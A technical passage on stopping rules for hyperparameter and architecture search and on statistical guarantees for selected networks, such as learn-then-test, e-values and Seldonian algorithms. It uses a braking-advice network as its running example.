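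Suppose the ten errors of the best braking candidate have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which makes the threshold about 0.28. At one stage, the lowest upper bound among the evaluated candidates is 1.40%, and the lowest lower bound anywhere is 0.90%. The regret bound is the difference, 0.50, so the search continues. Some evaluations later, the two bounds are 1.25% and 1.02%. The regret bound is now 0.23, which is below the threshold, so the search stops.

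This threshold is a sensible stand-in for $\epsilon_{\text{st}}$, but it does not meet the derivation's condition that $\epsilon_{\text{st}}$ cover the largest error among all candidates. It describes only the typical error of one estimate. With 200 independent, normally distributed estimates, the largest error would typically be nearly three standard deviations.

In the 2021 experiments, Makarova and colleagues tuned random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, on 19 small datasets. They compared each stopped search with a full run of 200 evaluations.

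| Stopping rule | Time saved, random forest | Time saved, XGBoost | Relative loss in test error, random forest | Relative loss in test error, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement for 10 rounds | 84% | 84% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| No improvement for 50 rounds | 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Regret bound below standard deviation | 32% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The regret-based rule lost almost no accuracy, but it saved much less time. A relative loss of 2% raises a test error from 10% to about 10.2%, so a team short of computing time could reasonably prefer the cruder rule. In some runs, stopping early even lowered the test error, because the longer search overfitted the validation data.

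The team also tested fixed tolerances on a table of small neural networks, where they could look up the true regret. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule stopped all 200 runs, and 41 of them had regret above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it stopped 112 runs, and 12 of them had regret above the tolerance. The bound therefore held in roughly 80% to 90% of the stopped runs, which makes the rule useful for saving computation but weak as a guarantee.

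### Simulating the regret

Subtracting one confidence bound from another can greatly overstate the regret. Suppose a search has ruled out every braking network except one, whose error lies between 0.8% and 1.2%. Its regret is zero because no other candidate remains, but the subtraction gives $\bar r$ = 0.4 percentage points, the width of the network's own interval.

Wilson's probabilistic regret bound avoids this problem by simulation. The method draws a function from the Gaussian process, which gives every candidate a possible score consistent with the data so far. It then checks whether the current best candidate scores within $\epsilon$ of the best score in that function. Over many draws, the share that pass this check estimates the probability that the candidate is within $\epsilon$ of the best.

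Wilson splits the permitted failure probability $\delta$ between two kinds of mistake. With $\delta = 5\%$, half covers the chance that the candidate is not good enough even though its modeled probability of being good enough is at least 97.5%. The other half covers errors in estimating that probability from a finite number of draws. The method starts with 64 draws and adds more until a confidence interval for the probability lies entirely above or below 97.5%.

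Wilson proves that the search eventually stops and returns a candidate within $\epsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$ "under the model", which means assuming that the Gaussian process correctly describes the scores. The proof also assumes that the search space is a cube of continuous settings, that the kernel changes gradually, and that the evaluated points would eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the cube.

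When Wilson supplied the correct model, between 96% and 100% of runs succeeded. On the noisier functions with two, four and six inputs, the rule stopped after a median of 23, 86 and 235 evaluations respectively, while the confidence-bound rule used its whole budget of 128, 256 and 512. When the search had to learn the kernel's parameters from data, the success rate on functions with four inputs was 88% or 92%, depending on the noise.

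The worst result was 64%, on Hartmann-6, a standard test function with six inputs. In a third of the runs, the model overestimated the function's smoothness, and the search settled in a local minimum of −3.20 instead of the global minimum of −3.32. Wilson recommends cautious assumptions about smoothness and a large fixed budget as a backup. The budget ends the search if the rule never triggers, but it does not prevent the search from stopping too early.

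### A bound that needs no simulation

Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, give a rule for GP-UCB that promises

$$P\big(f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\le\epsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $f$ is a score to maximise, such as accuracy, $x^*$ is the best candidate and $\hat x$ the one returned. The proof starts from a known argument. At step $t$, GP-UCB evaluates the candidate $x_t$ with the highest upper bound, so the optimum cannot exceed that bound:

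$$f(x^*) \le \mu(x_t)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x_t), \qquad f(x_t)\ge \mu(x_t)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x_t).$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the regret is at most $2\sqrt\beta\,\sigma(x_t)$. On a continuous domain, the proof applies the bounds only to a finite grid, so it adds a small term, $1/t^2$, to account for the gaps between grid points.

Wang and colleagues tighten this result. The upper bound must hold at every grid point because nobody knows where the optimum is, but the lower bound has to hold only at $x_t$, which the search has already chosen. The lower bound can therefore use a smaller multiplier, $\sqrt\eta$, and the main term becomes $(\sqrt\beta+\sqrt\eta)\,\sigma(x_t)$. In one of their examples, with four inputs at step 20, $\sqrt\beta$ is 10.2, $\sqrt\eta$ is 3.7 and $\sigma(x_t)$ is 0.01, so the main term falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

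Even with the improved bound, certifying a regret of 0.1 in this example requires $\sigma(x_t)$ to fall to about 0.007, for a function whose values have a standard deviation of 1 before any evaluation. Under this rule, the search can therefore use most of its budget checking a candidate that it found early.

The following results come from Wang and colleagues' comparison. Each cell gives the mean number of evaluations and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended within the tolerance. The target was 95%.

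| Problem and budget | Wang and colleagues | Wilson | Confidence-bound gap | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known model, 2 inputs, 128 | 77 (100%) | 6 (98%) | 10 (100%) | 128 (100%) |
| Known model, 6 inputs, 512 | 483 (100%) | 14 (96%) | 40 (100%) | 512 (100%) |
| Learned model, 6 inputs, 512 | 124 (72%) | 8 (20%) | 10 (18%) | 512 (100%) |
| Tuning a random forest, 128 | 57 (78%) | 15 (62%) | 16 (56%) | 128 (94%) |
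| Tuning an image classifier, 64 | 33 (76%) | 12 (60%) | 11 (60%) | 64 (88%) |

With a known model and six inputs, the new rule stopped only 12 of 50 runs before the budget ran out. At a higher noise level, it stopped one run. Most of the successes in these settings therefore came from runs that used the whole budget. Wilson's rule met the same target with 14 evaluations.

With a learned model, the new rule stopped much sooner and failed more often. A model that is too confident makes $\sigma$ too small, which triggers the rule early. On the two practical tuning tasks, the new rule saved about half the evaluations and succeeded more often than the other rules, but its success rate was still well below 95%. The comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to Wilson's rule, since every method had to use GP-UCB to choose candidates and Wilson's experiments used another strategy.

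Wang and colleagues classify both earlier rules as heuristic. That label is reasonable for the confidence-bound rule, because its bound holds only if $\beta$ is large enough, and common choices are much smaller than the theory requires. With four inputs at step 20 and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula that Wilson adopted from Makarova and colleagues gives $\sqrt\beta \approx 2$, compared with 10.2 in Wang and colleagues' example.

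The label seems too harsh for Wilson's rule, which does have a proof, although that proof also assumes a correct model. They object that the rule depends on sampling and numerical optimisation. If the optimiser misses the highest point of a simulated function, the current candidate looks closer to the optimum than it is. Wilson's experiments also capped the number of draws at 1,000 and used the estimate even when the confidence interval was still too wide for the guarantee. The program therefore departs from the proof in these ways, but a wrong model probably matters more, and it undermines all three rules.

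### Do architecture spaces meet the assumptions?

Wang and colleagues' theorem requires a convex domain, one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The set of 200 braking candidates isn't convex, because no network can have two and a half layers. Cell-based spaces consist of graphs, which are even further from a continuous range of settings.

This mismatch can be repaired in principle. For a finite list, the proof could apply the bounds directly to every candidate, without the grid. The length of the list would affect $\beta$ only through its logarithm. But GP-UCB must also find the candidate with the highest upper bound, which is easy with 200 candidates and generally impossible to do exactly with $10^{18}$ graphs.

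The assumption that $f$ comes from a known Gaussian process is harder to satisfy. Before training any architectures, someone would have to know how strongly the accuracies of any two are correlated. The theorem also assumes normally distributed noise with the same variance for every architecture, but accuracy varies more between training runs for some architectures than for others. Accuracy can also collapse when the learning rate is slightly too high, where a smooth model would predict a gradual decline.

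A stopping rule can still succeed when one of its assumptions is wrong. In tests by Wang and colleagues on functions with two inputs, all 200 runs ended within the tolerance even though the rule assumed the wrong smoothness. The 72% success rate with a learned model and six inputs is a more relevant warning for architecture search, which usually has more choices and no known model. Before relying on such a rule, a team should test it on a similar search space with a known optimum and count how often it succeeds.

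Some teams may care more about cost than about distance from the optimum. In *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the user define the trade-off, for example as accuracy minus a penalty proportional to the budget spent. If the full budget carries a penalty of 10 points, 90% accuracy at half the budget scores 85. Using the other half improves the score only if accuracy rises above 95%. Their method predicts how accuracy will change with further training and stops when the trade-off has worsened and looks unlikely to recover. This is a practical way to control spending, but it doesn't certify anything about the best candidate in the search space.

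### When a longer search gives a worse architecture

All these rules assume that extra searching wastes time but does little harm. DARTS, the gradient-based search over blended operations, often violates this assumption. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran it on a space of 81 architectures, all of which they had already evaluated. DARTS came close to the best one, but after about 40 passes through the data its choices got worse on test data. The blended network's validation error levelled off without rising, so a rule that waits for that error to stop improving would have stopped too late.

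This failure is known as the collapse of DARTS. The search usually comes to favour skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged and have no weights to train. In one search space that Zela and colleagues designed to expose the problem, each connection could use either a convolution, which applies trainable filters, or an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS selected noise for five of the eight operations in a cell.

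Zela and colleagues connect the collapse with the curvature of the validation loss. They calculate the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the architecture parameters. Its largest eigenvalue, $c$, measures how sharply the loss bends in its most curved direction. When DARTS keeps only the strongest operations, it moves the parameters some distance $s$ away from the minimum it has found. Close to a minimum, this can raise the loss by up to about

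$$\tfrac12\,c\,s^2.$$

With $s = 1$, the increase is at most 0.05 for a curvature of 0.1 and at most 0.5 for a curvature of 1. In the reported measurements, low curvature never led to a large drop in accuracy at this step. Across 24 architectures from one search space, the correlation between curvature and test error after retraining was 0.867.

Their stopping rule averages the curvature over five passes through the data and compares the average with its value five passes earlier:

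$$\text{stop if}\quad \frac{\bar c(i-5)}{\bar c(i)} < 0.75.$$

An increase from 0.30 to 0.38 gives a ratio of 0.79, so the search continues. An increase from 0.30 to 0.42 gives a ratio of 0.71, so the search stops and returns the architecture from five passes earlier.

The rule reduced the average test error in all 12 combinations of four search spaces and three datasets. In the space with the noise operation, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.95% to 4.17%. The largest improvement was on photographs of house numbers, from 9.88% to 2.80%. Each average covers only three runs, and some of the smaller improvements are within the variation between runs. Still, the rule is a sensible safeguard for ordinary DARTS because the average error fell in every combination.

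The explanation is less secure, because high curvature does not always mean collapse. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) also reports rising curvature in DARTS on the NAS-Bench search spaces. But Chu and Zhang (2020), in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, found good architectures while the curvature was high. They added random noise to the output of the skip connections during the search, which made the search less likely to favor these connections, and reached an average accuracy of 97.35% on CIFAR-10. A curvature rule could have ended some of their successful searches too early.

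*Λ-DARTS* (Movahedi, Adabinejad and colleagues, 2022) traces the collapse to the fact that all copies of the cell share one set of architecture parameters. The gradients from different layers point in almost unrelated directions and rarely cancel, so the search settles only once a single operation on each connection has nearly the whole share. Layers near the output have the strongest influence, and their gradients tend to favor skip connections. On this account, stopping early limits the collapse without removing its cause.

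The expression $r_t + 2\epsilon_{\text{st}}$ helps explain why a regret bound would not prevent the collapse. DARTS minimises the validation loss of the blended network, but the final network is different. The error term would have to include the difference between the two, which does not shrink with more validation data or a longer search. The curvature rule responds to a warning sign of this difference but does not bound the regret of the final architecture.

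### A near-optimal network that fails the braking specification

Suppose a stopping rule certifies, correctly, that the selected braking network is within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy. Two of the trained candidates have these differences between the "brake" and "hold" scores:

$$g_1(d,v)=-d+v+15.1, \qquad g_2(d,v)=-d+v+14.9.$$

Even the smallest of the 20 architectures can compute both. Within the specified region, the difference is lowest at the corner $d=20$, $v=5$, where the first network gives 0.1 and the second gives −0.1. The first satisfies the specification, and the second violates it in a small triangle at that corner.

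Suppose that 10,000 validation encounters are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 30. The networks disagree on about 33 of them. The expected number inside the triangle is 0.03, so almost certainly all 33 lie where the specification sets no requirement. If "hold" is the correct answer in 25 of the 33, the second network gets 17 more encounters right and scores 0.17 points higher. Both networks can therefore be within the certified 0.5 points, and the search could stop with either.

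Checking a single corner is enough only for networks as simple as these. In a network with several hidden layers, the lowest value can lie anywhere in the region. A verifier has to find it, and may run out of time first.

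## Do validation results guarantee how the selected network will perform?

Validation results do not guarantee performance, because every validation score depends partly on luck, and choosing the network with the best score tends to favor lucky networks as well as good ones. A low validation error therefore can't by itself support the average-error claim, which says that the share of wrong advice on new encounters is below a set limit. A statistical test on calibration data can support that claim if the test accounts for the number of candidates and the calibration data resemble the encounters on the road.

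### The luck of the best candidate

Suppose that all 200 braking candidates have a true error of exactly 5%, and that the engineer scores each one on its own 1,000 encounters. The standard deviation of one measured error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.69 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The lowest of 200 independent, normally distributed values is on average about 2.75 standard deviations below the mean. The best candidate will therefore appear to have an error of about $5 - 2.75 \times 0.69 = 3.1\%$, although its error on new encounters is still 5%. (Counting whole errors instead of using the normal approximation gives an apparent error of 3.2%.)

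This selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the best would appear to have an error of about 2.8%. More data reduce the bias, so with 10,000 encounters for each of the 200 candidates, the best would appear to have an error of 4.4%.

Real searches usually score all candidates on the same validation data. If the networks tend to fail on the same encounters, their scores rise and fall together, and the bias shrinks. It also shrinks if one candidate is so much better than the rest that it would be selected without luck. Therefore, 3.1% is close to a worst case for 200 candidates of equal quality.

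In this example, the bias distorts only the reported error, because all the candidates are equally good. A search does more damage when it rejects a good candidate for a worse one that scored better by chance.

### How often tuning makes things worse

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this second problem overtuning. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. If $\lambda_t^*$ is the incumbent after $t$ evaluations and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ is the true error of a configuration, overtuning is

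$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

Overtuning measures how much better the search would have done by keeping an earlier incumbent. Relative overtuning divides this difference by the largest improvement any incumbent achieved over the first configuration.

For example, suppose the first braking configuration has a true error of 6%, a later incumbent has 4%, and the final one has 4.5%. Overtuning is 0.5 percentage points, and relative overtuning is $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so the search lost a quarter of its 2-point improvement. If the final incumbent had an error of 6.5%, relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the engineer would have done better to keep the first configuration.

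To measure this, Schneider and colleagues re-analysed the published records of seven benchmark studies rather than running new searches. The records give both validation and test scores for the configurations tried. The studies covered many datasets and learning algorithms, including neural networks and methods based on decision trees. All the searches analysed were random searches or could be simulated as random searches from a fixed grid.

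About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, the value was above 1, which means the selected configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried.

That 10% is a share of the runs in which tuning helped at some point. Schneider and colleagues left out the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the test score by more than 0.001, because dividing by a gain near zero gives meaningless values. The severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all runs, plus any omitted runs in which the search started with a good configuration and moved to a worse one.

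The rate of overtuning also varied widely between studies. One had almost none, while two had some in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%. Results for neural networks also varied. They were among the more affected methods in two collections of tabular datasets, but three other studies of neural networks showed very little overtuning. Given this variation, a team can't assume a 10% risk for its own search.

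The most detailed data came from 14,400 random searches of 500 evaluations each, on ten classification problems. Here Schneider and colleagues could separate the influence of each choice with a regression model:

- Raising the amount of data from 500 to 5,000 examples cut the odds of overtuning by nearly half.
- Replacing a single validation split with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by almost 40%.
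- A small neural network had more than three times the odds of a simple linear model.
- Longer searches had higher odds, but the increase levelled off before the end of the budget.

The regret-based stopping rule of Makarova and colleagues reduced the extent of overtuning only slightly. Schneider and colleagues could test it only with five-fold cross-validation, where overtuning was already mild, so it may help more with a single split.

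One remedy is to choose the final configuration on data that the search did not use, though this can produce worse models. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, covering 118 datasets, in which a separate selection set made the selected models worse because it left less data for the search. Holding out calibration data has the same drawback, so the engineer gets a trustworthy statement about a network that may be slightly worse. This could be a bad tradeoff with a few hundred examples, but it is usually a good one with tens of thousands.

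### What sample bounds for tuning cover

A sample bound gives an amount of data large enough that chance has little effect on the result. For a fixed list of candidates, the bound can be derived from the number of candidates, as learn-then-test does below. This approach fails for a hyperparameter that can take any value in an interval, because there are infinitely many candidates.

Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma (2025), in *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks*, prove bounds for this case. They consider a team that faces many related tasks, each with its own dataset. The team tunes one hyperparameter $\alpha$ on a sample of $m$ tasks and uses the result on future ones. A carmaker might tune a setting on the braking data of 50 vehicle models and then apply it to the next model. The score of $\alpha$ on a task $x$ is the performance of the best possible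 weights:

$$u_\alpha(x) = \max_{w} f(x, \alpha, w).$$

A tiny change in $\alpha$ can lead to completely different best weights, so this score can jump as $\alpha$ varies. The proof limits how many times it can jump. In a classification task with a fixed set of examples, accuracy changes only when $\alpha$ or the weights $w$ cross certain boundaries, which divide all combinations of $\alpha$ and $w$ into $N$ connected regions of constant accuracy. Each region covers a single interval of $\alpha$, so the best accuracy at a given $\alpha$ can change only where some region begins or ends, which happens at no more than $2N$ values of $\alpha$.

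The infinitely many values of $\alpha$ therefore behave like a finite number of candidates on each task. If $\hat\alpha$ is the best value on the sampled tasks and $\alpha^*$ the best on average over all tasks, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[u_{\hat\alpha}(x)] - \mathbb{E}[u_{\alpha^*}(x)]\big| = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

The symbol $O$ means "at most a constant multiple of". Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the bound. Balcan and colleagues extend the result to losses that are polynomial within each region, under regularity conditions that they suspect are unnecessary.

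One of their applications resembles DARTS. Each unit of a network uses a blend $\alpha\, o_1 + (1-\alpha)\, o_2$ of two activation functions, the simple functions that a unit applies to its input. For a network with $L$ layers, $W$ weights and $k$ units, and $T$ examples per task, the bound becomes

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^2 W \log \Delta + LW\log(Tpk) + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the highest degree of the activation functions and $p$ the largest number of points at which one of them changes form. For functions like ReLU, both are 1, and the first term disappears.

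A difference in error rates can never exceed 1, so the bound is useful only once the square root falls below 1. With 1,000 examples per task and the constant set to 1, this takes about 380 tasks for the smallest braking network, which has 22 weights, and about 800,000 for the largest, which has 12,802. The theorem is valuable mainly because it shows that the required number of tasks is finite and how that number grows.

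The bound also doesn't settle the carmaker's question, because it concerns average performance over future tasks and doesn't limit the error of any particular network. It assumes that training always finds the best weights, which ordinary training does not ensure. And the score is based on the examples used to fit the weights, so a network that memorised them would score perfectly.

### Learn-then-test

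Learn-then-test does address the error of individual networks. Farzaneh and Simeone attribute the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues and focus on settings that an engineer can change without retraining, such as decision thresholds. The method works equally well for architectures if every candidate's weights are fixed before the test begins.

Suppose the carmaker has trained the 200 braking networks and kept 5,000 encounters as calibration data. The procedure has five steps.

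1. Fix the list of candidates $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$, here with $K = 200$.
2. Set a limit $\alpha$ on the true error and a failure probability $\delta$. Here both are 5%.
3. For each candidate, measure the error $\hat R(\lambda_k)$ on the $n = 5{,}000$ calibration examples and convert it into a p-value.
4. Compare each p-value with a threshold that allows for the number of tests.
5. Return any candidate that passed. If none did, return nothing.

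The test starts by assuming that a candidate is bad, meaning that its true error exceeds $\alpha$. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be in that case. For every $u$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a bad candidate's p-value is at most $u$ must be no greater than $u$.

Hoeffding's inequality provides such a number. For independent losses between 0 and 1, it states that the measured error falls $t$ or more below the true error with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. If the true error is above $\alpha$, a measured error of $\alpha - t$ is at least as unlikely as that. The p-value is therefore

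$$p_k = \exp\!\Big(-2n\,\big(\alpha - \hat R(\lambda_k)\big)^2\Big)$$

when the measured error is below the limit, and 1 otherwise.

With only one candidate, the engineer could accept it whenever its p-value is at most 5%. With 200 bad candidates and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes at that level would be $1 - 0.95^{200}$, or more than 99.99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most $\delta/K = 0.05/200 = 0.00025$. Each bad candidate then passes with probability at most 0.00025, and there are at most 200 of them, so the chance that at least one passes is at most 5%. The tests don't need to be independent for this to hold, which is important because all 200 candidates face the same encounters.

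Solving for the measured error gives the passing mark:

$$\hat R(\lambda_k) \le \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} = 0.05 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 4000}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.021.$$

With 200 candidates, a network passes only if its measured error rate is about 2.1% or less, which is at most 106 errors in 5,000 encounters. With only one candidate, the limit would be about 3.3%, or 163 errors.

Much of the strictness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for any loss between 0 and 1 and doesn't take into account how rare wrong answers are. When each answer is either right or wrong, Farzaneh and Simeone recommend exact binomial p-values, which give the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error were 5%. With them, the passing mark rises to about 3.9% for 200 candidates and 4.5% for one. There is little reason to use the Hoeffding version for braking advice, except that it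 is easier to calculate by hand.

With 95% probability, none of the candidates that pass has a true error above 5%. The engineer can then choose the fastest, smallest or easiest to verify, even after looking at the calibration results.

An engineer who has a good idea of which candidates are best can avoid the correction by using fixed sequence testing. The engineer ranks the candidates in advance, for example by validation error, then tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But one early failure rules out all later candidates.

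### What the published experiment shows

Farzaneh and Simeone compare learn-then-test with ordinary selection on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They trained 12 versions of a simple classifier and set both the error limit and the failure probability to 20%. Over 100 random divisions of the remaining data, the classifier chosen by ordinary selection exceeded the error limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for learn-then-test.

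The comparison is less clear than it looks because the two methods can differ only in runs where no configuration passed, and Farzaneh and Simeone don't say how many there were. Ordinary selection takes the configuration with the lowest measured error. Learn-then-test also took the lowest measured error, but only among the configurations that passed. A lower measured error never gives a higher p-value, so if any configuration passes, the one with the lowest error does too, and both methods pick it when given the same data.

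The one run described in detail used 10,000 calibration examples. The selected configuration's measured value was 16.1%, far enough below the 20% limit that choosing it would have been correct under either method. The violations must have come from harder conditions.

The experiment still fairly illustrates what the method does. If the engineer selects by the same error that the limit concerns, learn-then-test prevents the use of a network when the evidence that it meets the limit is too weak, but does not find a better one.

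### Testing in sequence with e-values

The tests described so far use a number of examples fixed in advance. If an engineer checks the p-values after every new encounter and stops at the first good result, the guarantee no longer holds, because each check is another chance for an inadequate network to pass by luck. This is inconvenient when labels are expensive, since a very good network may need fewer examples to show that it is good enough.

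E-values permit continuous checking. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is bad. It works like the balance of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the candidate is good. If $L_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a simple balance after $n$ examples is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + b\,(\alpha - L_i)\big).$$

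The bet size $b$ is chosen before each example and is small enough to keep the balance positive. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $b = 0.5$, a right answer multiplies the balance by 1.025, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.525. If the true error is exactly 5%, the average factor is $0.95 \times 1.025 + 0.05 \times 0.525 = 1$. If the true error is higher, the average factor is below 1, so betting on a bad candidate yields no expected profit.

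By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a balance ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, so the engineer can check the balance after every example. With $\delta = 0.05$, the Bonferroni correction for 200 candidates raises the required balance from 20 to 4,000.

A network that makes no errors reaches an e-value of 4,000 after 336 encounters, and one with a true error of 2% typically needs about 730. The Hoeffding test would need about 4,600 encounters to pass a network with a measured error of 2%, but most of that difference comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality, since an exact binomial test would need only about 600. The main advantage of e-values is that the engineer doesn't have to guess the sample size in advance.

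Adaptive learn-then-test, which Farzaneh and Simeone also describe, uses this freedom to choose which candidate to test next. It mostly tests candidates that look promising and occasionally tries others at random. The guarantee holds no matter when the engineer stops testing. For braking networks, the benefit depends on how much effort each test takes. Choosing which networks to test saves little if a recorded encounter can be replayed through all 200 with almost no effort, but it could save a great deal if each test requires a drive on a track.

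### Several requirements at once

A single limit on the rate of wrong advice is too crude for braking, because missing an obstacle is much worse than stopping needlessly. Suppose the carmaker wants the network to advise "hold" in at most 1% of encounters that call for braking, and "brake" in at most 5% of the others. The engineer can compute a p-value for each requirement and use the larger one. If a network violates either requirement, the p-value for that requirement is unlikely to be small, and the larger p-value is at least as unlikely to be small. Adding requirements therefore needs no further correction, but fewer networks can pass.

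Pareto testing, another method in Farzaneh and Simeone's survey, reduces the number of tests. It first uses separate data to look for candidates that no other candidate beats on every measure. This step excludes from testing, for example, a network that misses more obstacles and brakes needlessly more often than another. The method then orders the remaining candidates and applies fixed sequence testing.

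The requirement can also apply to a quantile rather than an average, such as the delay that 90% of cases stay below. This matters because a network whose advice comes 0.1 seconds late on average may occasionally be a full second late. Farzaneh and Simeone show how to test a quantile requirement. In their example, a scheduler for a wireless network, one configuration met a 10-millisecond limit on average delay but exceeded it at the 90th percentile. The configuration chosen by the quantile test met the limit at the 90th percentile as well.

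### Seldonian algorithms and the answer "no solution found"

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, build a similar test into the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies

$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the solution the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. For the braking limit, $g$ would be the true error minus 5%. The user defines $g$ and $\delta$, and the algorithm's designer has to ensure that the inequality holds. Thomas and colleagues used the idea to predict students' grades without treating either sex unfairly and to choose insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes.

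A typical Seldonian algorithm divides its data into two parts. It uses the first to train one solution that performs well and looks likely to pass the safety test. It then uses the second part to test that solution, and returns "no solution found" if the solution fails.

The Seldonian algorithm differs from learn-then-test mainly in how many candidates it tests. With 5,000 test examples and Hoeffding p-values, its single candidate passes with a measured error of at most 3.3%, while each of 200 candidates in learn-then-test needs 2.1% or less. But if the Seldonian algorithm chooses a poor candidate in the first part, it has no other to test and returns no network. The case for testing only one network is therefore stronger when the validation scores are more reliable.

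For a braking system, explicitly refusing to select a network is far better than selecting an unsafe one with a good validation score. A refusal can mean that no candidate is good enough or that there is too little data to tell. The carmaker can then collect more data, improve the candidates or accept a looser limit before running a new test.

Each further attempt adds to the risk of approving a bad network, even with fresh calibration data. Across 20 attempts at the 5% level, the chance of approving at least one bad network can reach 64%. The same risk accumulates with every new version of a system that keeps modifying itself.

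The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns a bad network, counting a refusal as a success. So it doesn't ensure that 95% of the returned networks are good. If all the candidates in a project are bad, the procedure will refuse at least 95% of the time, but every network it does return will be bad. A company that sees only the approvals, and never the refusals, can't tell how much to trust them.

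### When the calibration data no longer support the claim

The correction for 200 candidates works only if it counts every network compared on the calibration data. Suppose the engineer picks the best of the 200 using that data, then tests only that network on the same data. If all 200 have true errors just above 5% and fail independently, the lowest measured error on 5,000 encounters will be about 4.2%. The exact test for one candidate accepts measured errors up to about 4.5%, so it would almost always approve a network whose true error is above 5%. The corrected threshold of 3.9% would usually reject it.

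Correcting for every candidate the search could have returned also solves the problem, as long as the calibration data wasn't used to train the weights. This is feasible for 200 networks, but for the $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ architectures in the DARTS space, approving even a network with no measured errors would take about 9,000 examples with the Hoeffding test. Keeping calibration data out of the search is usually much simpler.

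The guarantee from the test also doesn't carry over if engineers retrain the selected configuration afterward, as they often do, on all available data, including the held-out data. Like a proof, the guarantee covers only the exact weights that passed, so it applies only if the engineer deploys that network.

The calibration data must also be independent samples from the conditions of use. Moments from the same drive often share a road, weather and driver, so 5,000 moments recorded over 50 drives are not 5,000 independent samples. The proofs above don't apply to such data, and the true uncertainty can be much larger than the calculated one. Using one moment from each drive would avoid the dependence within drives but leave only 50 examples.

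The result of even a well-run test may no longer hold if conditions change. Suppose a network errs in 1% of encounters by day and 12% at night. If a tenth of the calibration encounters were at night, its overall error is 2.1%, just low enough to pass the Hoeffding test. If 40% of encounters are at night once the cars are on the road, the error rises to 5.4%, above the limit the carmaker certified. The carmaker could not have predicted this increase from the pooled calibration data.

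The carmaker can reduce the danger by adding a separate limit for night driving to its requirements. This works only for differences that someone anticipated. It doesn't help with dangerous situations that rarely appear in the test data, which were probably the problem with the car controller that Prebet and colleagues examined.

### How many tests does a rare failure need?

Tests without a failure give surprisingly little information about rare failures. If the true failure rate is $q$, then $n$ independent tests all succeed with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

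$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the carmaker can claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In a fleet with 500,000 braking encounters a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 500 wrong decisions daily.

The table shows how many failure-free tests are necessary for various limits, always with 95% confidence.

| Limit on failure rate | One candidate, exact test | 200 candidates, exact test | One candidate, Hoeffding test |
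|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 830 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8,300 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 83,000 | 150 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8.3 million | 1.5 trillion |

Testing 200 candidates instead of one less than triples the number of samples required, a modest increase that allows a free choice among the candidates that pass. The Hoeffding test needs too many samples to be useful for rare failures, because its requirement grows with the square of $1/q$. In the exact test for one candidate, a single failure raises the requirement from 3,000 samples to about 4,700.

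Engineers can sometimes reduce these numbers by testing difficult encounters more often and weighting the results to match normal traffic. But they must know how common each type of encounter is and already suspect where the network fails.

Validation can easily miss a failure like the one in the previous section, where the network violates the braking specification only in a small triangle. If encounters are spread evenly over the full range of distances and speeds, about three in a million fall inside that triangle. An engineer would need more than a million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once.

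## Can the finished network be proved to satisfy a property?

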